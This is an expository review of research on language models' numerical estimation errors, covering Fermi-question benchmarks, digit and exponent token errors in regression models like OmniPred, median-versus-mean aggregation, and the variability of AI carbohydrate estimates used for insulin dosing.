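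Cacioli (2026) provides stronger evidence in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, which tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on simple sentences containing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In all 16 layers covered by the main test, the distance between the models' representations of two numbers depended more on the numbers' ratio than on their difference. Cacioli also counted six million whole numbers in web text and found that small ones are much more common than large ones. Theories of efficient coding predict a logarithmic scale under this condition, but the experiment did not vary the training text, so it can't show that the imbalance produced the scale.

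There is a large gap between these findings and the errors on Fermi questions. Cacioli studied how models represent numbers they read, up to 1,000, while realFP requires them to estimate unknown numbers up to 10<sup>90</sup>. A factor of ten is also the same distance everywhere on a logarithmic scale, so the scale alone would not make a model overestimate 10 and underestimate a trillion. That would require another cause, such as a habit of guessing middling values.

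It was also unclear whether the models used the scale. Mistral 7B had the logarithmic pattern, but it did no better than chance when Cacioli asked it which of two numbers written in digits was larger. Cacioli also altered Llama's hidden states along the direction that tracks magnitude. In an early layer, this shifted the model's comparisons four times as much as random alterations did. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was barely larger than that of random alterations.

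A further experiment weakens the analogy with human perception. In people and animals, the sense of a quantity becomes less precise in proportion to its size. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much the hidden state for a number varied from sentence to sentence in three models, and found slightly less variation for large numbers than for small ones. Compressed representations may still contribute to the pull toward the middle, but none of these studies connected them to a wrong estimate.

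### Errors in the answer key and unclear questions

Some of the models' apparent errors are errors in the answer key. Kalyan and colleagues warn that their annotators' facts are "not always fully accurate". For example, the answer for cigarettes is 6.9 trillion a year multiplied by 157 years, which assumes that people have smoked at the modern rate since the 1860s. That answer is certainly too high, but probably by less than a factor of ten.

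The Science Olympiad key has errors too. Pennsylvania covers about 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> square metres and a penny about 2.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, so covering the state takes about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> pennies. That is roughly 40 times the answer in the key, so a model that answered correctly would lose credit.

Fortuna and Bertalanič searched realFP for questions on which the models broadly agreed with each other but differed from the answer key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They found 29, or 5.5% of the questions. Four of these could be checked against an independent value, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing the 29 questions lowered the median miss only from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of about 72 to about 61.

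This search misses a wrong answer in the key if the models' estimates differ from each other or if the error is smaller than 1.5 orders of magnitude. It can also flag a correct answer when all the models make the same mistake, which the study found to be common. Still, the key would have to be wrong on a very large share of questions to account for models that miss by a factor of 100 on a third or more of them.

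Unclear questions also lower the scores. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the realFP test questions into 252 that were clear, neutral and concise and 304 that were not. One unclear question is how many golf balls, dropped into the world's oceans, would raise the water enough to submerge all land. Sources differ on what counts as the world's oceans. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.500 on the clear questions and 0.353 on the others, a difference of about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Its average miss on the clear questions was still 1.5 orders, with misses of more than three orders counted as three. GPT-4 and Llama 3 also did better on the clear questions, though the paper's scores for them on the two groups don't average to their overall scores.

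### Larger models and more room to reason

The size of a model affects how often it misses more than flaws in the questions do, but size alone doesn't determine the result. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 missed by more than a factor of 100 on 55.5% of the realFP questions, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so on 33.8%. gpt-oss-20b did better than both, though it has only 21 billion parameters and uses just 3.6 billion of them for each token.

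The answer format probably did more to raise the error rates. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning, limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and asked for the final number before the reasoning in both of their main prompts. A model that followed this format had to guess the answer to a multi-step problem and then justify the guess.

The study has no results from a reasoning model, so it can't show how much this hurts accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič excluded a sixteenth model, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, because it hit the token limit on most of its answers. They list longer reasoning among the remedies they didn't test.

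Sentinel's *REALFP* (May 2026), a web page, gives a frontier model the realFP test questions and asks it to show its reasoning. TextQL, a data-analysis company, reports a "strict accuracy" of 61.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 56.5% for GPT-4 on Fermi questions, and credits Claude's lead to its extended thinking. TextQL's figures come from a company blog with its own measures of accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with gpt-oss-20b's 34%, and newer models have long since replaced both of the models it tested. Still, the figures are consistent with the rise in realFP scores since 2021. The best current systems probably miss by a factor of 100 much less often than these 15 models did, but a study of small models that answer before they reason can't show how much less often.

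## How one wrong token produces an extreme number in OmniPred

When a chat model gives a wildly wrong answer to a Fermi question, the cause is hard to identify, because the model may have chosen a wrong factor, made an arithmetic error or written the wrong unit. A model that outputs only a number is easier to study. *OmniPred* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, built at Google DeepMind, and gives an early account of how its wildly wrong answers arise.

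OmniPred predicts the result of an experiment from a written description. The description might list a spam filter's settings, such as a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.5, and name the quantity to predict, such as accuracy in percent. The model then writes a number, such as 72.5. Song and colleagues trained the 200-million-parameter model from scratch, partly on records from Google Vizier, a service for tuning computer systems and other experiments. Vizier's database holds more than 70 million series of experiments, which the paper calls studies.

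For many numerical predictors, target values must first be rescaled to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. OmniPred needs no rescaling, so one model can be used for studies that measure very different things, from accuracies below 1 to quantities in the hundreds of millions. But because its output isn't limited to a fixed range, it can also answer 725,000 when the answer should be a percentage.

### One wrong token at a time

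OmniPred writes a number using one token for the sign, one for each digit and one for the exponent, the power of ten that multiplies the digits. For example, 72.5 becomes a plus sign, the digits 7, 2 and 5, and an exponent of −1, because 725 × 10<sup>−1</sup> = 72.5. The software lets the model choose only tokens that form a valid number, so even a wildly wrong estimate has the right form.

| Token that goes wrong | Sign, digits and exponent | Value | Log error |
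|---|---|---|---|
| None | + 725, −1 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Last digit | + 726, −1 | 72.6 | +0.0006 |
| First digit | + 125, −1 | 12.5 | −0.76 |
| Exponent | + 725, 3 | 725,000 | +4 |

If neither the correct number nor the model's output starts with a zero, a wrong first digit changes the value by a factor of nine at most. A single wrong token can then make the answer 100 or more times too high or too low only if it is the exponent. Song and colleagues report that OmniPred's extreme outliers usually came from a wrong exponent or a wrong significant digit.

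### Why ordinary training treats these slips alike

OmniPred learned with the usual cross-entropy loss. For a number made of the tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>K</sub>* and a description *x*, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

Each term of the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose the model gives it 90% and puts the other 10% on one wrong token. The loss for that position is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, whether the wrong token is a 6 in the last place or an exponent of 3. The expected absolute error is 0.01 with the wrong last digit and about 72,500 with the wrong exponent.

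A model that matched the true probabilities perfectly would have the lowest possible loss, and it would get exponents wrong no more often than the data made unavoidable. Real models match them imperfectly, and an error in the exponent counts no more in the loss than an error in the last digit. Song and colleagues weighted all tokens equally for simplicity, and they suggest giving more weight to the more significant ones.

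### The median, the mean and the most likely of 64 answers

Song and colleagues drew 64 answers to each test question at temperature 1 and compared three ways of combining them. They divided each error by the gap between the largest and smallest values in the study, so an error of 0.15 is 15% of that gap. Some questions came from AutoML, software that automatically searches for a good machine-learning model, and others asked for the values of synthetic mathematical functions.

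| Rule | Error on AutoML | Error on synthetic functions |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Most likely of the 64 answers | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.23 | 0.01 |

On AutoML, the median's error was about a third lower than the mean's. Song and colleagues suggest that wild answers were common enough to distort the mean but not the median. The most likely answer did little better than the mean, perhaps because it is a single answer, so nothing offsets a wrong exponent. The model had learned the synthetic functions almost perfectly and no longer produced outliers, so all three methods did equally well on them.

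The test understates how far extreme answers can shift the mean, because Song and colleagues capped each error at 1. Suppose a study's values run from 0 to 100 and the true value is 72.5. If 63 answers are right and one is 725,000, the mean is about 11,400. Divided by the study's range of 100, the error is about 113, but the cap reduces it to 1.

A median of 64 answers varies little by chance, so most of the remaining error of 0.15 must come from mistakes that recur across answers or from noise in the experiments. The model's training affected the error more than the choice of rule did. When Song and colleagues trained the model on records that used meaningless codes in place of the settings' names, the median's error on AutoML rose to 0.43. A model trained only on the synthetic functions had an error of 0.98, almost at the cap. Further training on AutoML data reduced that to 0.45.

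Answers that were more spread out tended to have larger errors. Across 641 AutoML studies, Song and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the standard deviation of the answers and the error of their mean, and an average rank correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation arises because a single outlier increases both quantities. With the median and a matching measure of its uncertainty, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. For a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, they were only 0.25 and 0.31. Still, a correlation of 0.56 means that the spread accounts for less than a third of the variation in error.

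### Number formats that limit the damage

Putting the exponent before the digits does not solve the problem. When Song and colleagues tried it, the error on AutoML stayed at 0.15 for a model trained on many studies and rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24, for models trained on one study at a time.

Dropping the exponent is a more effective change. The software scales every value to a range from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in the training data, and the model writes only the digits after the point. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, compared this format with two that have exponents, on 100 tasks in which a small network predicted a number from the other values in a table row. In the scaled format, the network wrote eight binary digits, so it could give only 256 different answers, all within the range. A wrong first digit moved the answer by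 half the range.

The scores below are *R*<sup>2</sup> values for the predictions, averaged over the 100 tasks, with 128 answers to each question. *R*<sup>2</sup> is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and it has no lower limit. The filter discards outlying answers before the software combines the rest.

| Format | Median | Mean | Median after filter | Mean after filter |
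|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to a fixed range | 0.61 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Digits, then exponent | −2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | −6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Exponent, then digits | −3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | −2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.59 | 0.62 |

In the scaled format, where wild answers are impossible, the mean did slightly better than the median. In both formats with exponents, even the median of 128 answers still had enormous errors. *R*<sup>2</sup> squares the errors, so a few bad predictions could account for these scores. The scores therefore show how large the worst errors were, but not how common they were.

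When the digits come before the exponent, the median's score corresponds to errors about 50 million times smaller than the mean's, but the median did no better than the mean when the exponent came first, most likely because most of the 128 answers to the worst questions were wildly wrong. A filter can then help only if it uses something besides the majority of the answers, such as the range of values in the training data. The scaled format also uses that range, but the network can never predict a value outside it, and one extreme value in the training data stretches the scale for all the others.

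Song and Bahri kept the exponent and protected it from errors by taking a majority vote over repeated copies of the number. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which restore damaged messages. If three copies of 72.5 have exponents of −1, 3 and −1, the vote gives −1. The network has the earlier copies as input when it writes the later ones, so the copies are not independent runs. They also warn that too many repetitions may make the task harder to learn.

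Song and Bahri also tried a binary code from coding theory that limits how far a change in one digit can move the value, but it did not improve the predictions, perhaps because it was harder to learn. Lowering the temperature can filter out rare outliers, but it also distorts the spread of the answers. Song and Bahri found that a temperature of about 1 reproduced the true distribution best.

### Training on the size of the error

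Other researchers changed the loss instead of the format. Some methods add a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's digit and the correct one, so writing 8 for 7 is penalized less than writing 1 for 7. Chen and colleagues object that these penalties still apply to one token at a time. If the true value is 100, the answers 101 and 200 each have one digit that is off by 1, so they receive the same penalty, although the second error is 100 times as large as the first.

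Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. The network writes 16 complete numbers for each question, and the software compares each one, *ŷ*, with the true value *y*. The reward is the negative of the squared error, measured in standard deviations (*σ*) of the training data:

$$R = -\left(\frac{\hat{y} - y}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

If the true value is 100 and the standard deviation is 50, the answer 101 scores −0.0004 and the answer 200 scores −4. In the more successful of the two versions tested, training makes an answer more likely if it scores higher than the network's greedy answer and less likely if it scores lower.

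In the scaled format, reinforcement learning raised the median's *R*<sup>2</sup> from 0.61 to 0.65. With the digits first, it raised the median's *R*<sup>2</sup> from −2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 0.61, but the mean's was still about −4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. With the exponent first, it only halved the median's enormous negative *R*<sup>2</sup>. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces outliers in most cases but can't eliminate them.

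They also tested it on models that predict how computer programs will perform. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) had already used a model like OmniPred to predict how efficiently Google's computing clusters would use their resources. Its squared error was up to 100 times lower than that of methods that work from tables. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to programs' memory use and running time. For two solutions to the same programming problem, their model predicted memory use of 5,488 and 10,489.5 bytes, and the true figures were 5,464 and 9,672.

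Chen and colleagues further trained a released version of this code model on the running times of GPU programs. Each prediction was the median of 64 answers.

| Further training | *R*<sup>2</sup> | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.003 | 0.54 |
| Cross-entropy loss | −225 | 0.56 |
| Three kinds of distance penalty | −482 to −264,000 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.001 | 0.60 |

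Further training with cross-entropy loss or distance penalties produced errors so extreme that the median could not remove them. Reinforcement learning avoided this, though its score of −0.001 is no better than always predicting the average. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues also had to compress the extreme values in the data and set a floor of −50 on the reward so that a few huge errors would not dominate the training. They trained only one model with each method, so the ranking of the methods may be partly due to chance.

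Rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. It barely changed while *R*<sup>2</sup> fell to −264,000, so a good rank correlation is no evidence that a model avoids wildly wrong numbers. Akhauri, Song and colleagues rely mainly on rank correlation in their study of code.

### Predicting a number without writing digits

A regression head is a small network that converts a language model's hidden states directly into a number without generating digits, so there is no exponent token to get wrong. Its training can also penalise larger errors more heavily. It normally gives the same answer to the same input, so the error is the same in every run and repetition doesn't reduce it.

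Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, built a head that reads the hidden states in several passes and refines its summary each time. They attached it to four language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested it on six sets of ratings, such as how well a translation preserves the meaning of the original. The typical error was 12.6% of the rating scale, compared with 18.9% when they trained the same models to write the rating as text and 25.1% when they only prompted them. The longest scale ran from 0 to 100, so the test shows better accuracy on ratings but provides little evidence about wild outliers.

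Akhauri and colleagues found the opposite on a different task, predicting the accuracy of neural networks from descriptions of their structure. Their digit-writing model had a rank correlation of 0.80, while a simpler regression head reached 0.72 with scaled targets and 0.48 without scaling. Heads can also give extreme values. Song and Bahri had to force their head's output to stay between 0 and 1 because it otherwise made very large errors when trained on little data.

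### What carries over to chat models

Chat models write ordinary decimals, which have no exponent token, but other tokens can change the scale just as easily. Leaving out the decimal point turns 72.5 into 725, and an extra group of three zeros makes an amount 1,000 times larger. Scientific notation is especially vulnerable to such errors. *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression* (2026) gives 1e-10 as an example of a number in text form, and dropping the minus sign turns it into 1e10, which is 20 orders of magnitude larger.

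In ordinary decimals, the scale also depends on where the number ends. A model that has written "7" may end up with 7, 72.5 or 7,250,000. A token may contain several digits, so one wrong token can change more than one digit. The tokenizer in Google's T5, for example, splits 1234.5 into "12", "3" and "4.5".

Akhauri and colleagues compared the two ways of writing numbers in one of their code models. The rank correlation was about 0.75 with a separate token for each digit and 0.65 with ordinary text, or 0.70 if the part of the model that writes the answer had already been trained on general text. Ordinary decimals therefore made the task somewhat harder for this small model, but the test does not show whether they caused more wild answers.

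The same study gave the task to GPT-5-Thinking, one of OpenAI's leading chat models in 2025. More examples in the prompt improved its predictions, but even with about 50 examples, it ranked programs on all four datasets less accurately than the small trained model did. With no examples, its predictions of memory use on one dataset correlated negatively with the true values.

The biggest difference is that a chat model may write assumptions and a calculation before its number, while OmniPred goes straight from the description to the sign and digits. Song and Bahri leave open the case where a model writes such text first. Fortuna and Bertalanič traced most errors on Fermi questions to wrong factors, and most of the error in their tests recurred in every run. OmniPred's token errors are therefore a good explanation for outlier runs but a poor one for runs that agree on a wrong number.

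People who use a hosted chat model can't change its number format, training or output head. Su and Lease note that their method requires training, which is a barrier to using it with such models. Users can still take the median of repeated runs and reject values outside known limits, such as a spam filter accuracy above 100%.

Developers can also change how the model is trained. *DEL* (2026) proposes a training loss that concentrates the probability on fewer digits, arguing that reliable systems need to produce numbers consistently. This should reduce the spread between runs but not the error they share.

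Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in Chen and colleagues' tests. The entropy of the network's answers, a measure of how widely they vary, fell by more than half. Single answers became more accurate, but the original network did better when they drew many answers and kept the one closest to the truth. They warn that this narrowing makes the spread of answers a less reliable guide to the network's uncertainty. A model trained this way may produce fewer outliers, but its answers may also agree more closely when they are wrong.

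## The median against the mean, the mode and a single run in a marble-counting test

*Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) tested the median on ten chat models by asking them how many marbles, sweets or coins fill a small container. For three of the models, the median of 30 runs had an error thousands of times smaller than the mean's. For GPT-4, the median was barely more accurate than a single answer.

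### From crowds to repeated runs

The idea comes from the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a group's combined estimate is often more accurate than most of its members' estimates. In 1906, visitors to a livestock fair guessed how much an ox would weigh once butchered, and the statistician Francis Galton studied 787 of the guesses. The middle half of these guesses spanned 74 pounds, according to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton, puts the median at 1,207 pounds and the true weight at 1,198, a difference of less than 1%.

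Galton (1907) argued that a crowd's verdict must be the median, because a majority of its members would reject any other figure as too high or too low. *Statistical Investigations* also quotes Galton's complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". However, few people at the fair made extreme guesses, and the mean guess of 1,197 pounds was even closer to the truth than the median.

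Averaging can also improve one person's repeated guesses. Scientific American's *Are Three Guesses Better Than One?* describes a study in which the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people trivia questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger for people who made their second guess three weeks later.

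This gain has a limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, a blog post about similar research, the error of a growing crowd of different people approached zero, while the error of one person's repeated guesses levelled off at about half the error of the first guess. The remaining error is common to all of that person's guesses. Runs of one model resemble one person's guesses more than a crowd's, because they all share the same training. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, adds that even human crowds often beat a randomly chosen member only modestly, and that the benefit depends on the members' errors being weakly correlated.

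Repeated runs have an advantage over a person's second guess because each run starts in a fresh context, with no memory of earlier answers. Asking for several estimates in one reply loses this advantage. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2%. In a separate request for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Across the models studied, asking for several estimates at once did not reliably reduce error.

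### The marble questions

Chuang and colleagues paired five containers (a measuring cup, a shot glass, a Starbucks cup, an Altoids tin and a playing-card box) with three items (marbles, M&Ms and US quarters) to make 15 questions. They filled each container by hand three times and took the median count. The true answers range from 13 marbles in the shot glass to 382 M&Ms in the Starbucks cup.

Each model answered every question 30 times at temperature 1, reasoning step by step. The researchers compared the median, the most common answer and the mean of the 30 runs with a single answer at temperature 0. They also asked 230 participants from a US university the same questions, and kept about 65 answers per question from people who knew both the item and the container well. The table shows the relative error averaged over the 15 questions.

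| Model | Median | Most common answer | Mean | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 1,593 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.57 | 28.1 | 80.4 | 12.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.33 | 33.7 | 55.7 | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.25 | 88.4 | 3,705 | 36.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.55 | 2.17 | 239 | 1.31 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 4.80 | 2.80 |
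| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Human crowd | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median had the smallest error for every model and for the human crowd. The mean was usually the worst choice. For nine of the ten models, averaging 30 runs gave a larger error than asking once at temperature zero. GPT-4's scores of 1.00 for the median and 1.04 for the single answer are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of about 0.24 and 0.30.

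A very small number of runs can produce the largest figures in the table. GPT-3.5 gave 450 answers, and a single one about 700,000 times too high would be enough to raise the average error of its mean to 1,588. The standard error of that figure is almost as large as the figure itself, as happens when nearly all of the error comes from one question or even one run.

In a case Chuang and colleagues describe, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers, from 0 to 73,384, when asked how many marbles fill a measuring cup. The highest came from a run that put the cup's volume at 3,844 cubic inches, about 266 times too large. The 0 came from reasoning that no marble would fit. The median was 81, only 31% above the true answer of 62.

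### What counts as a good score

A program that answers zero to every question has a relative error of 1.0. Five of the ten medians, including GPT-4's, had errors at least that large. Mistral 7B's median was useless, even though it reduced the error by a factor of almost 400.

Always answering 24 would score even better, at about 0.65, ahead of the medians of six models and close to the human crowd's 0.57. Someone would need to know the true answers to choose 24, but its score shows that getting 0.6 or 0.8 takes little skill.

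An answer of twice the true count scores 1.0, the same as an answer of zero, though it is far more useful. Chuang and colleagues don't report log errors. With only 15 questions, one bad median can change a model's average considerably.

### Why a majority vote suits estimates badly

Researchers often combine a model's runs by majority vote, called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) defines the method for answers from a fixed set, where several runs can reach the same answer by different reasoning, but numerical estimates seldom repeat exactly. When all 30 answers differ, as they did for Mixtral and the measuring cup, Chuang and colleagues choose one at random, so the "majority" answer is no better than a single run.

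A vote can also pick a wrong answer, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that extra samples only reinforce the error if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Chuang and colleagues gave Mistral 7B Tesla's revenue for the first quarter of 2023 and asked for the same quarter of 2024. Nine of the 30 runs answered 0, some after reasoning that nobody could know the figure. That made 0 the most common answer, while the median was close to $25.7 billion and the true figure was $21.3 billion.

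Those zeros were failures to answer rather than estimates, and they may have made the median look more accurate than it was. Removing them would leave only the higher answers, whose median would be at least as far from the truth.

### Whether outliers explain the gain

Chuang and colleagues conclude that the reason for the median's advantage remains unclear. They considered whether it works by limiting the influence of outliers, but found no consistent link between the shape of the answers' distribution and the size of the gain. On the marble questions, the correlation between the gain and skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of answers is, ranged from −0.52 to 0.41 across the models. The standard deviation of the answers showed no clear relationship with the gain either.

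However, they measured the gain over the majority answer, not over the mean. An outlier shifts the mean in proportion to its size but usually doesn't change which answer is most common. Skewness therefore need not predict this gain, even if outliers are the only reason the mean fails.

Skewness is also a poor measure of how far off an outlier is. If 29 answers are similar and one is far too high, the skewness is a little over 5 whether that answer is 1,000 or a million times too high. With only 15 questions, a correlation must also be stronger than about 0.51, in either direction, to stand out from chance.

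Outliers explain the enormous errors of the mean. Mistral 7B's average of 10,005 means that at least one of its 450 answers was more than 10,000 times too high. Outliers probably also explain much of the median's advantage over a single answer, since any single run may produce one. GPT-4's mean scored 1.29, so it had few extreme answers for the median to remove.

### Questions about 2024 and two elections

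The second set has 15 questions about later events, mostly in 2024, and each question states an earlier figure. For seven of the nine models tested, the median's relative error was between 0.08 and 0.10. Repeating the earlier figure would have given an error of about 0.085, so these medians show little forecasting skill. The median did protect against wild answers, since Llama 2 13B's error was 0.09 with the median and 4,636 with the mean.

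In the third set, the models estimate Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state and Washington, D.C., in the 2024 presidential election, given the results since 1976. Most answers to these questions fall in a narrow range, and the median had little advantage over the mean. To two decimal places, the mean was more accurate for three models and the median for two, and they tied for the other five. On this set and the previous one, a median of five runs was more accurate than a majority vote of 30 runs.

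Chuang and colleagues converted Llama 2 7B's estimates into electoral votes. Donald Trump actually won 312 of the 538. The median gave him 194, the mean 191, the temperature-zero answers 176 and majority voting 148. The mean gave Kamala Harris more than 100% of the vote in several states, an error that the median avoided. But all four methods predicted the wrong winner, because the model consistently overestimated the Democratic vote.

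The median helped less consistently with estimates for the 2025 German federal election. Eight models estimated the Social Democrats' share in each of the 16 states from results going back to 1980. The median was the most accurate of three methods for only one model, Llama 2 70B. The median's error ranged from 0.55 to 1.11, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for the US states. GPT-4's majority answer had an error of exactly 1.00, as it would if the most common answer for every state had been zero.

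Chuang and colleagues suggest that models contain less information about countries other than the United States. The election was also unusually hard to predict from past results, since the party's national share fell from 25.7% in 2021 to 16.4%. A model that gave the 2021 share as its estimate would have been more than 50% too high in every run.

### Newer models

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Fortuna and Bertalanič put the same 15 marble questions to 14 open models, most of them newer, at a temperature of 0.4 and with the answer before the reasoning. Taking the median of 30 runs typically reduced the error by only 1.1%, and by 35.5% at most. However, they measured error on a logarithmic scale, which gives wild answers much less weight. All 14 models overestimated on average, and taking the median can't correct that bias.

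More capable models still produce some outliers. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered eight questions 30 times each. One question was how much it would cost to rebuild the New York subway, and the reference answer was $450 billion. Gemini's median was $1.05 trillion, 2.3 times the reference answer, while its mean was about five times the reference answer.

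The median had no general advantage on the other questions. The published figures provide 21 comparisons, including the subway question but leaving out one that all three models answered almost exactly. The mean was closer to the truth in 12 and the median in 9. This is consistent with Galton's ox, where the guesses contained few extreme values and the mean did slightly better.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, estimate the number of plastic discs in photographs of 14 jars. The jars held 38 to 589 discs. The typical error of a single estimate was a factor of about 3.0. Averaging one estimate from each model reduced it to about 2.8, and letting the three models discuss the photograph and agree on a number reduced it to about 2.5. Discussion did not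 reduce the error in groups made up of copies of one model.

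## Repeated carbohydrate estimates from the same meal photographs

Estimating the carbohydrate in a photographed meal is similar to estimating the number of discs in a photographed jar, but some people with diabetes use the carbohydrate estimate to choose a dose of insulin. An error that would hardly matter on a Fermi question can therefore lead to a dangerous dose.

### From grams of carbohydrate to units of insulin

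Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood sugar. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it, so they inject it or wear a pump. *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes* explains that carbohydrate is the main cause of the rise in blood sugar after eating. The insulin dose for a meal therefore depends largely on how much carbohydrate the meal contains. Most automated insulin delivery systems still need the user to enter that amount by hand.

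The calculation is a single division:

$$\text{dose in units} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate in grams}}{\text{grams covered by one unit}}$$

A person with an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio of 1:10 takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, so a meal with 40 grams needs 4 units. Any error in the carbohydrate estimate causes a proportional error in the dose. If the estimate is too low, blood sugar stays high after the meal. If it is too high, the extra insulin can cause hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), and in severe cases the person may lose consciousness and need help.

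### 26,904 answers about 13 photographs

Tim Street, who writes about diabetes technology, measured how much language models' carbohydrate estimates vary when they are given the same meal photograph repeatedly. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a blog post from April 2026, summarises the results. Street took 13 photographs of real meals with a phone and sent each one about 500 times to each of four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This made 26,904 queries. Every query used the same prompt, which Street adapted from iAPS, an open-source insulin delivery system, so it resembles what a real app sends. The temperature was 0.01, according to the methods section of Street's preprint, as quoted by the forum commenter YeGoblynQueenne.

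Each of the four models still gave different answers when shown the same photograph repeatedly. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean). It also gives the gap between the highest and lowest answers, converted to insulin at 1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate.

| Model | Median variation | Median gap (units) | Largest gap (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
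| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 2.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 | 42.9 |

On a typical photograph, most answers were fairly close together. For a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate, a variation of 11% is a standard deviation of 5.5 grams, or about half a unit of insulin. The gaps between the highest and lowest answers are much wider because they depend on only two of about 500 answers, and they would probably be smaller if Street had asked 50 times. They show how bad a single answer can be, but not how often a user would get one that bad.

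### A paella and a cheese sandwich

The largest gap came from a photograph of a paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the dose would range from 5.5 to 48.4 units, a difference of 42.9 units that could kill someone.

The highest estimate is 8.8 times the lowest, which is less than one order of magnitude, so this range is unremarkable on the logarithmic scale used for Fermi questions. If the true value were 163 grams, both extremes would be within a factor of 3.2 of it, and Fortuna and Bertalanič would count both as correct to the order of magnitude.

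The models made a different kind of error on a cheese sandwich. Each of its two slices of bread had 20 grams of carbohydrate, according to the packet, and the cheese added almost none, so the correct answer was 40 grams. Claude and both Gemini models answered about 28 grams. Claude's 510 answers varied by only 0.3%, and all were about 12 grams too low. GPT-5.4's answers varied widely around a mean of 74 grams.

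| Estimate | Carbohydrate | Dose at 1:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Paella, lowest from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 g | 5.5 units |
| Paella, highest from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 484 g | 48.4 units |
| Sandwich, packet label | 40 g | 4.0 units |
| Sandwich, Claude and both Gemini models | about 28 g | 2.8 units |
| Sandwich, mean from GPT-5.4 | 74 g | 7.4 units |

A median would protect a user from the extreme paella answers. If one answer in ten is far too high, for example, the median of five runs is far too high less than 1% of the time. The user would get a figure near the middle of Gemini's answers, but Street had no reference value for the paella to show whether that figure is right.

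The median of Claude's answers for the sandwich is 28 grams whether the user asks five times or 510, so the dose is still 1.2 units too small. Checking the spread first, as Izzard and colleagues do with their confidence score, would make the wrong estimate look more reliable, because answers this close together would score almost the maximum of 1.

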